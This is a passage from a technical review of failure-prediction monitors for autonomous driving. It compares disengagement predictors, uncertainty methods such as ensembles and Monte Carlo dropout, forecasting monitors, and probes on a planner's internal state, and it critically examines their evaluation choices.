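On the 14 hours of driving, the combined monitor predicted failures seven seconds ahead with over 85% accuracy, at a false-positive rate of 20%. That false-positive rate would be a serious problem in normal driving. If one in 100 ten-second stretches ended in a disengagement and the monitor caught 85% of those, then over 10,000 stretches it would raise 85 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones. Only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

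The images helped most several seconds before a failure, when the model could recognise difficult situations such as crowded intersections, and ego state helped most just before it, when the car braked suddenly or swerved. In Kuhn's thesis, the image model alone predicted over 82% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, while the ego-state model improved noticeably in the last three seconds.

A monitor can recognise a difficult place without recognising that the car is about to fail there. BMW's cars drove more slowly before disengagements than in the randomly chosen sequences, and the ego-state model seems to have relied on this difference. It tended to raise false alarms when the car was moving slowly and to miss failures when the car was moving fast. A stricter test would compare junctions where the car needed help with similar junctions where it didn't.

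### Sequences of planned trajectories

A car approaching an obstacle may plan to pass it on the left, then a moment later on the right, while still driving straight ahead. Its successive plans conflict even though its motion is not yet unusual. In *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2021) trained a monitor to detect such patterns, using more than 2,600 disengagements from over six months of test drives.

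Each planned trajectory in this data has 30 points and covers the next three seconds. The car makes a new plan ten times per second, and the monitor reads 30 plans in a row, a total of 1,800 numbers. Kuhn rotated each sample to a common direction so that the model could not learn, for example, that failures happen when the car drives north. Two LSTM layers with 100 units each read the sequence, and four more layers turn the result into a failure probability.

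The 2021 paper reports a gain of more than 3% in a ROC analysis over earlier methods that used low-dimensional data (a few numbers per moment instead of whole images). In the thesis, the gain over ego state is about 2%, with AUROC, a summary of the ROC analysis, rising from 0.852 to 0.872. The test set had about 260 sequences of each kind, which gives each AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.016, so this gain could be due to chance.

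The timing of the gain does fit the idea behind the monitor. Planned trajectories were the better signal when the disengagement was at least three seconds away, and ego state was slightly better in the last three seconds. Plans also bent more and became shorter as a disengagement approached. But an LSTM given only each plan's curvature and length reached an AUROC of 0.779, so the full sequences of points contained useful information beyond these two measures.

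Kuhn also tested every combination of the three signals by averaging the models' probabilities. Accuracy here is averaged over all prediction times, from seven seconds before the disengagement to the moment it happens.

| Signals | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ego state | 78.8% | 0.852 |
| Planned trajectories | 79.6% | 0.872 |
| Camera images | 85.1% | 0.915 |
| Ego state and planned trajectories | 81.1% | 0.883 |
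| Ego state and camera images | 88.2% | 0.953 |
| Planned trajectories and camera images | 88.8% | 0.956 |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 |

Images improved the monitor most, raising the AUROC by 0.073 when added to ego state and planned trajectories. Adding planned trajectories to the other two signals raised it by only 0.003, and adding ego state to the other two did not change it. Either ego state or planned trajectories improved the image-only model considerably, but using both was hardly better than using one. With all three signals, the monitor predicted over 86% of failures seven seconds ahead, with a false-positive rate below 15%.

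### Why these studies cannot test internal access

All of these monitors treat the car as a black box, using the driving software's inputs and outputs but not the activations in between. Eckehard Steinbach, who led the group, presented this as an advantage in TUM's press release, *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*: "we completely ignore what the car thinks". Such a monitor can find weaknesses that the car's own models do not represent. It also works with any driving system, but it must learn from a record of that system's failures.

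These studies cannot show whether internal state would have helped predict disengagements. The results for camera images show that the scene contains a lot of information about coming disengagements that is missing from the car's motion and plans. The activations that driving software computes from such images might contain the same information in a more usable form, or might lack it.

Two of Kuhn's baselines provide at most weak evidence on this question. For one, he trained five networks to predict steering angles from BMW's camera images and used the variance of their predictions as a failure score, which reached an AUROC of 0.635. The other compared the car's actual steering with the prediction of one such network and reached 0.578. These networks were stand-ins for BMW's driving software, so their uncertainty may not match that of the system that was driving. Kuhn's own monitors also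 learned from examples of failure, which neither baseline did.

Kuhn suggests relaxing the black-box assumption in future work by giving the monitor lists of detected objects or the predicted movements of other road users. This would give the monitor more of the car's outputs, but testing a monitor that reads internal state would require the network's activations.

### Disengagement as a failure label

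Disengagements are attractive as a failure label because crashes on supervised test drives are very rare, and safety drivers label difficult situations as part of their normal work. But the label records a decision to stop autonomous driving, and that decision can be wrong. Kuhn acknowledges that not every disengagement prevented a crash. A cautious driver may take over where a colleague would have waited, so a monitor partly learns the habits of the drivers who produced its data. And if the car makes a dangerous plan and the driver does not notice, the moment is labeled a success.

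If the software automatically disengages whenever another vehicle comes too close, a monitor can score well by predicting when that rule will apply. Kuhn considers manual disengagements more critical to safety, because the car would otherwise have kept driving, and he proposes separating manual from automatic disengagements in future work.

Researchers can also try to filter the records by cause. *DRARL* (2025), a method for improving driving software from its disengagements, models how each nearby road user is likely to move and checks whether the actual movement was extremely improbable. In one case, a pedestrian sped up when the model had predicted that they would give way. The method correctly identified 92.5% of 2,400 frames from "casual" disengagements and 94.7% of 600 frames from disengagements that the driving policy had not caused. Such filtering could make the label cleaner, but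 it cannot recover failures that no driver noticed.

The label is clearer when the reasons for taking over are few and explicit, which they are not in city driving. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) trained a small pavement robot on 1,926 disengagements from 17.4 kilometres of travel. A person took over if the robot hit an obstacle, entered the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do so. A network used a camera image to predict whether possible steering commands would lead to a disengagement, and the robot chose commands with a low predicted risk.

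Access to data is another obstacle. The BMW papers report that no public recordings of real disengagements were available, and other groups cannot rerun the experiments without BMW's data. California publishes disengagement reports from companies that test there. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes how researchers have used the dates and mileage in these reports to estimate how often disengagements occur. Training a monitor, however, requires sensor data from the seconds before each event.

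### Road data from 2026

Two newer datasets make such recordings available to researchers. Both come mainly from ordinary drivers supervising driver assistance that controls steering and speed, so their results do not carry over directly to BMW's test cars. They do show how much the results depend on which takeovers and inputs are chosen.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeover clips from 364 drivers. About 60% showed a turn, a lane change or a stop at a traffic light or sign, so a monitor trained on all the clips would partly learn where drivers wanted to go. The clips were hard to sort even by eye. A second round of labelling agreed with the first on only 79.4% of a sample of 325.

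In the remaining clips, Wang and Zhou studied cases in which the car was closing in on a vehicle ahead. They compared how fast the gap shrank, relative to its size, with the rate a model of human braking would have produced. Drivers were more likely to take over when the assisted car closed in faster than the model would have. Adding this comparison to a predictor based on the two vehicles' motion raised its AUROC from 0.756 to 0.765. At a threshold that raised alarms in about 5% of episodes without a takeover, the predictor caught 48% of takeovers, but only 29% at least one second ahead. The data cannot show what would have happened if the driver had not intervened.

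The clips also contain a source of leakage, because in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system registered a disengagement. A monitor that reads vehicle motion just before the recorded event may therefore detect the driver's own intervention. The median delay was only 0.08 seconds, so this is unlikely to explain BMW's results seven seconds before a takeover, but it could inflate accuracy immediately before the event.

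*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such leakage can matter. Its models used five seconds of data to predict whether the driver would take over within the next three. With the driver's pedal and steering inputs included, the best model reached an average precision of 0.514, compared with a chance level of 0.120. The researchers then withheld those inputs and ended each takeover example at least one second before the driver acted. The best average precision fell to 0.070, compared with a chance level of 0.035. Giving the models 30 to 60 seconds of data did not help.

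This shows that a takeover predictor needs to be tested with the driver's reaction hidden. It does not refute the BMW studies, because drivers of assisted cars often take over for reasons unrelated to a failure, and average precision on rare events is not comparable with accuracy on balanced data.

BATON also includes a small comparison with forecasts from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose network outputs a probability that the driver will disengage the system. On the recordings that contained these forecasts, their average precision was 0.293, while a separate model trained on vehicle signals reached 0.771. But the separate model received the driver's pedal and steering inputs, so the comparison does not show that outside signals are better than internal ones. The stricter test would be fairer, but it had only nine positive examples with openpilot forecasts.

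## Simulated lane-keeping: network uncertainty against forecasts from outputs

The BMW studies could not test monitors with access to the network's internal state. In a simulator, researchers can train the driving network themselves, so they have its weights as well as its outputs, and they can produce as many failures as they need. Several studies from 2023 and 2024 took this approach with the simple task of keeping a car in its lane.

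The usual network is DAVE-2, a small design from NVIDIA that takes one image from the front camera and outputs a steering angle. There are no other road users and no planned trajectory. Researchers train the network on images of a sunny track and let it drive laps in the Udacity simulator at about 30 miles per hour. They then add rain, fog, snow or darkness, or replace the network with a "mutant", a version with a deliberate training fault such as wrong labels. The system fails when the car leaves the track, and the monitor has to warn before that happens.

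The driving is closed-loop, but the monitors scored recordings afterwards, so their alarms could not affect the driving. The three main studies in this section all used the same 30 recorded laps in bad weather, ten each in rain, fog and snow.

### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Both methods obtain several answers to the same image and measure how much they differ. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's neurons at each step to keep the network from depending on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on. The network processes the same image many times with different neurons switched off, giving a slightly different steering angle each time. The average of these angles is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty score.

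A deep ensemble gets its answers from separate networks. Engineers train the same design *N* times on the same images, starting from different random weights, and each network then processes the current image once. If the steering angles are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and their average is *m*, the spread is

√( ((*s*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*s*ₙ − *m*)²) / *N* )

If five networks output steering angles of 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 and 1.8 degrees on a sunny straight, the average is 2 degrees and the spread is 0.14. In fog, they might output −4, 6, 1, 9 and −2 degrees. The average steering command is still 2 degrees, but the spread is now 4.9. The spread grows because training pushes the networks towards similar outputs only on images like those in the training data. The method fails when all five networks make the same mistake, which can happen because they learned from the same data.

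Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles do not read activations, unlike the probes and novelty scores described earlier. Monte Carlo dropout requires permission to change how the network runs, and often to retrain it with extra dropout layers. Building an ensemble requires the training data and the network's design.

### How well uncertainty predicted failures

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested both methods on 265 failures. The failures came from the 30 bad-weather laps, 21 laps in extreme conditions such as snow at night, and mutants driving in sunshine.

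To set an alarm threshold without examples of failure, the researchers took the highest uncertainty score in each short window of a normal sunny drive and fitted a probability distribution to these values. They then set the threshold so that only a chosen share of normal windows, such as 0.1%, should exceed it.

The comparison also included two older monitors, SelfOracle and ThirdEye. SelfOracle uses only camera images. It compresses and reconstructs each image with a network trained on normal driving, and a poor reconstruction indicates an unfamiliar scene. ThirdEye needs access to the driving network's internals because it computes attention maps, which show the parts of the image that most influenced the steering.

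The table gives averages over all conditions and over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead, unless marked otherwise. Recall is the share of failures that a monitor caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | Recall three seconds ahead | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 83% | 13.6 ms |
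| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 84% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 84% | 17.7 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 64% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 82% | Over 100 times an ensemble's |

Ensembles did best, beating both older monitors by a statistically significant margin on a score that combines precision and recall, with more weight on recall. Monte Carlo dropout was no better than SelfOracle on this score, because it caught more failures but raised many more false alarms. Increasing the number of runs from 32 to 128 did not help.

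The paper's abstract reports that ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms". This was true of the ensemble of 50 in extreme weather. Ensembles of 5 and 10, which a car could run more easily, had a precision of only 42% there, so more than half of their alarms were false. The precision estimates are also rough, because false alarms were counted on only one sunny drive for each of the three sets of failures. All the figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Grewal and colleagues chose the settings and threshold that gave each monitor its best results on these same failures.

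The clearest advantage over SelfOracle was on mutants, where the ensemble of 5 caught 92% of failures and SelfOracle 57%. A faulty network driving in sunshine receives familiar images, so an image-based monitor has little to detect. But the ensemble's advantage may not come from internal access, because the networks that disagreed were apparently not the ones that had been driving. The recordings came from an earlier project's networks, while Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for their ensembles and kept only those that drove reliably. On the mutant recordings, these sound networks disagreed about images from a car that a faulty network was steering. They may have reacted to the car's unusual position on the road, which requires no access to the faulty network.

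### Forecasting the distance to the limit

By contrast, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, did not use the network's internal state, because buyers of learned components often have no access to it. They also point out that a wrong output is not always dangerous. For example, a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a lorry may still keep a safe distance from it.

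Their monitor therefore predicts a violation of a safety requirement instead of an error by the network. Suppose a vehicle must stay within *L* metres of the centre line, and its measured distance from that line at time *t* is *d*ₜ. The safety metric is

*y*ₜ = |*d*ₜ| − *L*

which is negative while the vehicle is within the limit and zero or positive once it has reached or passed it. The monitor forecasts the next *h* values:

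(*ŷ*ₜ₊₁, …, *ŷ*ₜ₊ₕ) = *g*(*h*, *y*ₜ₋ₖ…*y*ₜ, *o*ₜ₋ₖ…*o*ₜ, *x*)

Here *g* is a trained forecasting network, *o* stands for the monitored component's outputs, *k* is the length of the history the monitor uses, and *x* describes the scenario, for example the weather or time of day.

The forecast for each future moment is a probability distribution, so the monitor can base its warnings on the unfavourable tail. Suppose the limit is 5 metres and an aircraft is 3.8 metres from the centre line, so *y* is −1.2. The median forecasts of *y* for the next three seconds are −0.9, −0.6 and −0.3, which would raise no alarm. The 99.5th percentiles, which the true values should exceed only once in 200 cases, are −0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. A monitor that uses the tail raises an alarm because the largest of these is above zero.

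Sharifi and colleagues tested the method on two systems. The first steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway's centre line, using a small network, TinyTaxiNet, to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from camera images. The researchers ran 1,996 simulations of about 200 seconds each, varying the time of day, cloud cover and starting position, with limits of 5 metres for distance and 5 degrees for heading. The second system was DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator, also with a 5-metre limit. It had only 175 short episodes, less than 1% as much data as for the aircraft.

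They compared four forecasting networks. Seq2Seq and MQCNN summarise the past with convolutional layers and output all future values at once. The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) also outputs them all at once, but uses attention to weigh past moments. DeepAR forecasts one step at a time and feeds each forecast into the next, so its errors can accumulate. It also cannot take the component's outputs as input, so it relies on the scenario and past values of the safety metric.

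For forecasts three seconds ahead, TFT gave the best balance of precision and recall in all three tests at every tail setting. The table shows how its results depend on the part of the distribution it uses.

| Requirement | Median: precision / recall | 95th percentile: precision / recall | 99.5th percentile: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's distance from centre line | 99.3% / 98.5% | 96.7% / 99.7% | 92.4% / 100.0% |
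| Aircraft's heading | 80.4% / 61.8% | 51.5% / 81.5% | 30.8% / 93.2% |
| Car's distance from centre line | 88.0% / 62.7% | 71.4% / 91.8% | 60.5% / 98.5% |

The nearly perfect result in the first row came from an easy test. In many simulations, the aircraft settled into following an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one. The reported error counts imply about 49,000 windows with a violation in roughly 1,040 runs, or about 47 per run, although only about 40 seconds of each run were used for testing. Once an aircraft had broken the limit, it seems to have stayed beyond it for almost the whole test. If so, the monitor was mostly predicting that an aircraft already off course would still be off course three seconds later. A rule that checked the current distance from the real line might have scored nearly as well, but Sharifi and colleagues compared the four networks only with each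 other.

Heading violations were much briefer, at about five windows per affected run by the same calculation, and they are a better test of prediction. When TFT caught 93% of them, more than two in three of its alarms were false.

The tests also used the last fifth of each run, after the forecasting networks had trained on the earlier part. They therefore measure how well a monitor performs later in a run whose earlier data was used for training, and the results could be worse in a new scenario.

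The experiment does not establish how much the component's outputs contribute. At the 99.5th percentile in the car test, DeepAR, which ignores those outputs, caught 91.1% of violations with 61.0% precision, while TFT caught 98.5% with 60.5% precision. But the two networks also differ in design, so the outputs may not explain the gap. In the aircraft tests with a 12-second forecast, DeepAR gave the best overall predictions of the four. Comparing TFT with and without the component's outputs would measure how much they add.

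TFT needed about 2 milliseconds per forecast on a data-centre graphics processor and used at most 700 megabytes of memory. Sharifi and colleagues did not test it on the kind of computer a vehicle carries. The monitor also needs an accurate measurement of the aircraft's distance from the centre line while it is moving, for example from satellite positioning. Because that measurement is independent of the camera network, the monitor can detect drift even when the network's own estimate is wrong.

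### Testing whether outputs stay consistent

A third kind of monitor runs the driving network a second time on an altered image. In a mirror image of the road, a left-hand bend becomes a right-hand bend, so the steering angle should change sign. If the network steers 5 degrees to the right on the original image and 2 degrees to the left on the mirrored one, the two steering angles are inconsistent by 3 degrees.

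*MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) used this inconsistency as an uncertainty score. Its monitor, MarMot, can mirror, darken or blur the image, add noise, or change the contrast. All of these changes except mirroring should leave the steering angle almost the same. MarMot smooths the score over the last ten images and raises an alarm when it exceeds the highest value from normal driving by more than 10%. It needs no weights or activations, but the user must be able to run the network on images of their choice, so a log of past outputs would not be enough.

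The main test used a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that followed lanes of coloured tape on a laboratory floor at about 0.4 metres per second. Ayerdi and colleagues made it leave its lane by giving it faulty networks, corrupting its camera images with effects such as fog or blur, or changing its surroundings, for instance by shining a torch or covering the tape. They also tested the monitors on simulated DAVE-2 drives.

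The table shows the share of failures that each monitor caught. Where there are two figures, they are for the robot's two circuits.

| Monitor | Robot: faulty networks | Robot: corrupted images | Simulator: faulty networks | Simulator: bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirrored image | 100% / 100% | 35% / 65% | 43% | 54% |
| MarMot, changed contrast | 77% / 77% | 6% / 4% | 88% | 17% |
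| SelfOracle, best simulator version | 0% / 0% | 9% / 10% | 79% | 100% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 53% / 33% | 31% / 37% | 22% | 26% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 50% / 33% | 0% / 0% | 46% | 17% |

MarMot was the best monitor for faulty networks in both settings, but the best alteration differed between them. An engineer would have to choose the alteration before knowing which failures will occur. SelfOracle was best in simulated weather, where it caught every failure but raised false alarms in 17% of normal recordings. When Ayerdi and colleagues changed the robot's surroundings, monitoring with the mirrored image caught four of nine failures on one circuit and five of nine on the other.

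On normal laps, the mirrored-image monitor raised only three false alarms, all on the second circuit. It raised many more when conditions were unusual but the robot stayed in its lane. On the first circuit, it raised an alarm in 50% of the recordings with harmless image corruption, compared with 35% of those in which corruption drove the robot out of its lane. This may be partly because harmless recordings lasted a full lap, which left more time for an alarm, while harmful corruption usually drove the robot out of its lane within about seven seconds. Even so, an alarm on that circuit was a poor indication of whether the corruption was dangerous.

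For faulty networks, the main problem was that the threshold was too low. On the first circuit, the mirrored image raised false alarms in 53% of the faulty-network recordings in which the robot completed its lap. But its scores were always higher when the robot left the lane (AUROC 1.0), so a higher threshold could have separated the two groups in these recordings. MarMot's results for these failures barely changed when the alarm had to come four seconds before the robot left its lane.

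### Whether internal access is more accurate but too costly

Sharifi and colleagues say that many monitors with access to the network's internal state are more accurate than those without it, but need too much memory and computing power for small onboard computers. They cite earlier work for this and did not run such a monitor themselves. The studies by Grewal and Ayerdi compare the two kinds directly, and their results conflict.

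In Grewal and colleagues' tests, ensembles were more accurate than the image-based SelfOracle, and small ensembles were also faster. ThirdEye was less accurate overall than SelfOracle and extremely slow. In Ayerdi and colleagues' simulator tests, SelfOracle and at least one version of MarMot beat the ensemble on both weather and faulty networks.

The weather results are especially hard to reconcile because both studies used the same 30 laps, apart from one day-and-night recording that Ayerdi and colleagues added. An ensemble of ten DAVE-2 networks caught 92% of failures in Grewal and colleagues' study and 26% in Ayerdi and colleagues' study. The alarm threshold probably explains much of the difference. Grewal and colleagues fitted a distribution to normal scores and chose the setting that worked best, whereas Ayerdi and colleagues set the threshold 10% above the highest normal score, which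 one odd moment in a normal drive can raise. The threshold cannot explain all of the difference, because the ensemble also had a lower AUROC than SelfOracle in the second study (0.732 compared with 0.900), and AUROC does not depend on a threshold.

The two studies also built their ensembles for faulty networks differently. Ayerdi and colleagues trained ten networks with the same fault as the driving network, and this ensemble caught 22% of the failures. Grewal and colleagues used sound networks, which caught over 90%. The shared fault may explain the difference, because networks that have it can produce the same wrong steering angle. If so, the useful signal was the driving network's disagreement with sound networks, which a company could measure by training its own networks, without access to the internals of the supplier's.

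The computing time and memory required depend on the hardware and the size of the network. On a desktop processor with 16 threads, Grewal and colleagues' ensemble of 5 took 2.5 milliseconds per image. On the robot's own computer, which had 100 milliseconds to process each image, an ensemble of 10 took slightly too long and Monte Carlo dropout took 175 milliseconds. Most versions of MarMot stayed within the limit. Five copies of a DAVE-2 network, at 4.7 megabytes each, take little memory, but five copies of a planner like UniAD would take much more.

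None of the three studies compares an ensemble with a forecast of the vehicle's position, even though all three had the same weather recordings. TFT's recall of 98.5% is not comparable with the ensemble's 92%, because Sharifi and colleagues counted every three-second window with a violation, including those in which the car was already beyond the limit, while Grewal and colleagues counted only warnings before the car left the track.

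### Newer work on both approaches

Monte Carlo dropout has since given useful results in a simulation with many interacting cars. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 simulated trips into ten equal groups by uncertainty. In the least uncertain group, 1.01% of trips ended in a collision, off the road or short of the destination, compared with 14.96% in the most uncertain. The score ranks trips by difficulty, but an alarm on every trip in the most uncertain group would be false about 85% of the time. Dropout looks less promising on large planners. Xiong and colleagues found that on UniAD it trailed their best learned monitor by 26 points of AUROC.

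Other researchers have extended forecasting to monitors that cannot measure position directly. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) trains a separate network to compress camera images and predict how the compressed scene will develop, then estimates the probability that the vehicle will stay safe. The monitor forecasts its own representation of the scene, so it does not need the driving network's internal state. In tests on a simulated racing car and two other simple control tasks, forecasting the scene before estimating safety worked better over long horizons than predicting safety in one step.

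*Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) adds a statistical guarantee to a forecast much like Sharifi and colleagues'. The method predicts how far a car will deviate sideways during a manoeuvre and uses conformal prediction to put an interval around the estimate. If the interval extends beyond the permitted deviation, the method classifies the manoeuvre as infeasible. It treats the controller as a black box, but the paper leaves its application to AI-based controllers for future work.

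Forecasts can also help test a system before its release. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) predict a simulated car's future positions to find near misses, then vary those situations until the car fails. Their tool exposed 38% more failures than a leading failure predictor.

*Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance* (2025) introduced a monitor for commercial lane-keeping systems, whose internals are closed to outsiders. The monitor uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to predict disengagements one to three seconds ahead. It is meant for finished products driving on real roads, where worn lane markings, complex road layouts and bad weather occur naturally.

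## Recorded city driving: does internal access improve failure prediction?

None of the simulator studies tested a monitor of internal state and a monitor of planned paths on the same failures. In September 2026, Advani and colleagues compared monitors with and without internal access on recorded drives, using two very different networks, the planner VAD and the map-making network LaneSegNet. Internal state predicted the failures of both networks well, but a monitor without internal access predicted them better. Adding internal state to that monitor produced no gain distinguishable from chance.

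### Three questions about internal state

Advani and colleagues first asked whether novelty scores track a network's errors, and then whether a probe can predict failure from internal state.

A probe can succeed even if internal access is unnecessary, because the planner's outputs may predict failure just as well. The last question was therefore whether internal state improves a monitor that already has the other signals. To measure this, the researchers trained the same kind of small network with and without the internal state and tested both on the same frames.

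They made all their choices, including alarm thresholds, on the training drives and used the validation drives only for the final test. When they divided the training data, they kept all frames from one scene together, because neighbouring frames look almost the same and a monitor could otherwise score well by memorizing them. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they repeatedly drew whole scenes at random and recalculated the difference. They counted a gain as "statistically resolved" only if the range containing 95% of the results (the confidence interval) excluded zero.

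### Planning with VAD

The internal signal in the main VAD tests was the 512-number plan token, which draws on the road-user and map tokens. The alternative monitor received 24 numbers: three for the driving command, nine for the ego state and twelve for the six points of the planned trajectory.

Under the first failure label, a plan fails if it deviates from the human driver's path by more than 2 metres on average over three seconds, or if it collides with a road user and the human's path does not. Checking the human's path for collisions too helps to remove false ones. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that a coarse collision check registers collisions for about 2% of the paths that human drivers safely drove. Of the 5,119 validation frames, 1,606 (31.4%) were failures under this label.

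| Signals | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of front-camera features | 0.500 | 0.312 |
| Novelty of the bird's-eye-view grid | 0.526 | 0.320 |
| Ego state and command | 0.753 | 0.546 |
| Planned trajectory and command | 0.815 | 0.666 |
| Plan token | 0.844 | 0.712 |
| Planned trajectory, ego state and command | 0.900 | 0.839 |
| All of these except the novelty scores | 0.890 | 0.823 |

The novelty scores were close to useless for VAD, although the best one for LaneSegNet had reached 0.729. Coarse features may be part of the reason. For VAD, Advani and colleagues averaged each feature over the whole front image or the whole grid, which removes where in the scene something unusual occurred. For LaneSegNet's grid, they kept four regions separate.

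The table also shows that the result depends on the baseline. The plan token beat the ego state alone and the planned trajectory alone, so a study with only one of these baselines would have favoured internal access. But a monitor that used both the ego state and the planned trajectory clearly beat the plan token.

Suppose each monitor rejects the fifth of these plans that it scores as riskiest, about 1,024 frames. Based on the failure rates that Advani and colleagues report for the remaining frames, the plan-token monitor would reject about 787 failures, compared with about 908 for the alternative monitor and about 885 for the monitor with all the signals.

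The result was the same when the researchers dropped collisions from the label and counted only an average deviation above 2 metres as failure. The plan token reached an AUROC of 0.868, the alternative monitor 0.924 and the combination 0.917. The combined monitor had to use the same drives to learn which of its 536 inputs to ignore.

### The circularity objection

The deviation label measures the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. The alternative monitor reads the planned path, so it already has one of the two paths used to compute the label. Advani and colleagues raise this objection themselves and accept that a strong result on such a label is unsurprising.

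The ego state probably supplies much of the other half. Zhai and colleagues built AD-MLP, a small network that plans without camera images, using only the car's recent positions, speed, acceleration and driving command. Its planned points over three seconds were on average 0.41 metres from the human driver's. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past positions because a human driver had produced them, and the error was still only 0.59 metres. VAD's error on the same measure was 1.06 metres when its final network received no ego state.

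A monitor with the ego state and the command may therefore estimate the human's path more accurately than VAD does. It could then detect large deviations by comparing this estimate with VAD's plan, without any information about the scene. That would explain why the two signals worked so much better together, because the ego state contains no information about the plan and the plan alone is a poor guide to the car's actual speed.

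Many of VAD's deviations were errors of speed or timing. After three seconds, the planned position was more than 1 metre ahead of or behind the human's in 79.2% of eligible frames, but more than 1 metre to the side in only 31.5%. A plan can fail the 2-metre test on speed alone. If the human driver approaches the junction at 8 metres per second and the plan has the car travelling at 6.8, the gap grows by 1.2 metres every second and averages 2.1 metres over the six points. The plan then counts as a failure, even if slowing down a little would have been safer.

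### Ego state as a shortcut on nuScenes

The ego state predicts the human's path so well partly because driving in nuScenes is simple. Li and colleagues classified 73.9% of the data as straight driving, where the human usually kept roughly the same speed and direction. A planner that learns from this data can do well by continuing the car's current motion and using little information about the road.

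Li and colleagues tested how far VAD relies on this shortcut by altering the inputs to a version whose final network receives the ego state. When they replaced every camera image with a blank one, VAD could no longer detect any objects, but its average error over three seconds rose only from 0.60 to 0.77 metres. Its collision rate rose more noticeably, from 0.67% to 1.21%. When they left the images alone and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 4.41 metres.

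Jiang and colleagues left the ego state out of VAD's final network in their main nuScenes tests to avoid this kind of shortcut. But Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* that VAD already uses the ego state when building the bird's-eye-view grid, so later tokens can contain traces of it. A probe on the plan token may therefore succeed partly by picking up a signal that the car's own sensors provide directly.

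Given these findings, any monitor tested on nuScenes needs to be compared with the ego state as a baseline. The findings also limit what the audit can establish about other planners and roads. In tests by Li and colleagues, giving the ego state to VAD's final network reduced its three-second error from 1.06 to 0.60 metres. A planner that receives the car's measured speed should make fewer speed errors, leaving fewer for a monitor to detect by comparing the plan with that speed.

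On more varied roads, the ego state may also be a worse guide to what a good driver would do. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that recreates real traffic in simulation, covers a broader range of driving behaviour than nuScenes. It reports that AD-MLP deviated most from the human's path among the planners tested, and that its success rate was only 1% when it controlled the car. A monitor that relies on the same signals as AD-MLP might lose some of its advantage on such roads, but the audit did not include such data.

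### Labels that depend on hidden geometry

To answer the circularity objection, Advani and colleagues added two labels that depend on parts of the scene the alternative monitor cannot observe. Under the clearance label, a plan fails if it would bring the car within 1 metre of another vehicle or a pedestrian, based on the annotated boxes in nuScenes. Under the boundary label, a plan fails if the car's outline would touch the edge of the mapped road at a moment when the human-driven car's did not. The table gives AUROC, then AP.

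| Failure label | Share of failures | Plan token | Planned trajectory, ego state and command | All signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 m from a road user | 12.8% | 0.705 / 0.226 | 0.703 / 0.229 | Not reported |
| Contact with the road boundary | 15.3% | 0.780 / 0.365 | 0.818 / 0.454 | 0.802 / 0.422 |

The alternative monitor again did better on road boundaries, and adding the plan token did not help. Boundary contact is useful as a separate label because a planner can avoid other road users by leaving the road. Li and colleagues found that the optimiser at the end of UniAD lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of boundary contact from 1.72% to 7.83%.

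For clearance, the two monitors were about equally weak, which is surprising because the plan token draws on the tokens for other road users, while the alternative monitor has no information about where those road users are. Advani and colleagues also tried a probe that read the tokens of the 32 road users VAD had detected most confidently, but it reached only 0.697. Either VAD's tokens contain little usable information about clearance, or these small probes could not extract the information that is there.

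The clearance label may be part of the problem because it includes plans that pass a parked car as closely as the human driver did, which is normal on narrow streets. A monitor might score above chance just by recognising slow driving in a crowded area. The audit also provides weaker evidence for clearance than for the other labels because it reports no combined monitor for clearance. The two signals could achieve similar scores by detecting different failures, in which case a monitor using both would do better.

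The two labels reduce the circularity but do not remove it, because both still depend on the planned path. A path that swings far to one side is more likely to touch a boundary on almost any road. This does not make the comparison unfair, because a carmaker without internal access could read the same path. The more serious concern is that a monitor can score well without detecting danger, and another of the audit's labels is a clear example.

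### How turning inflates the scores

Advani and colleagues also counted a plan as a failure if its direction during the last of the three seconds differed from the human's by more than 10 degrees. The plan token reached an AUROC of 0.910, the alternative monitor 0.922 and the combination 0.925. But the driving command alone, which can only be left, straight or right, reached 0.795.

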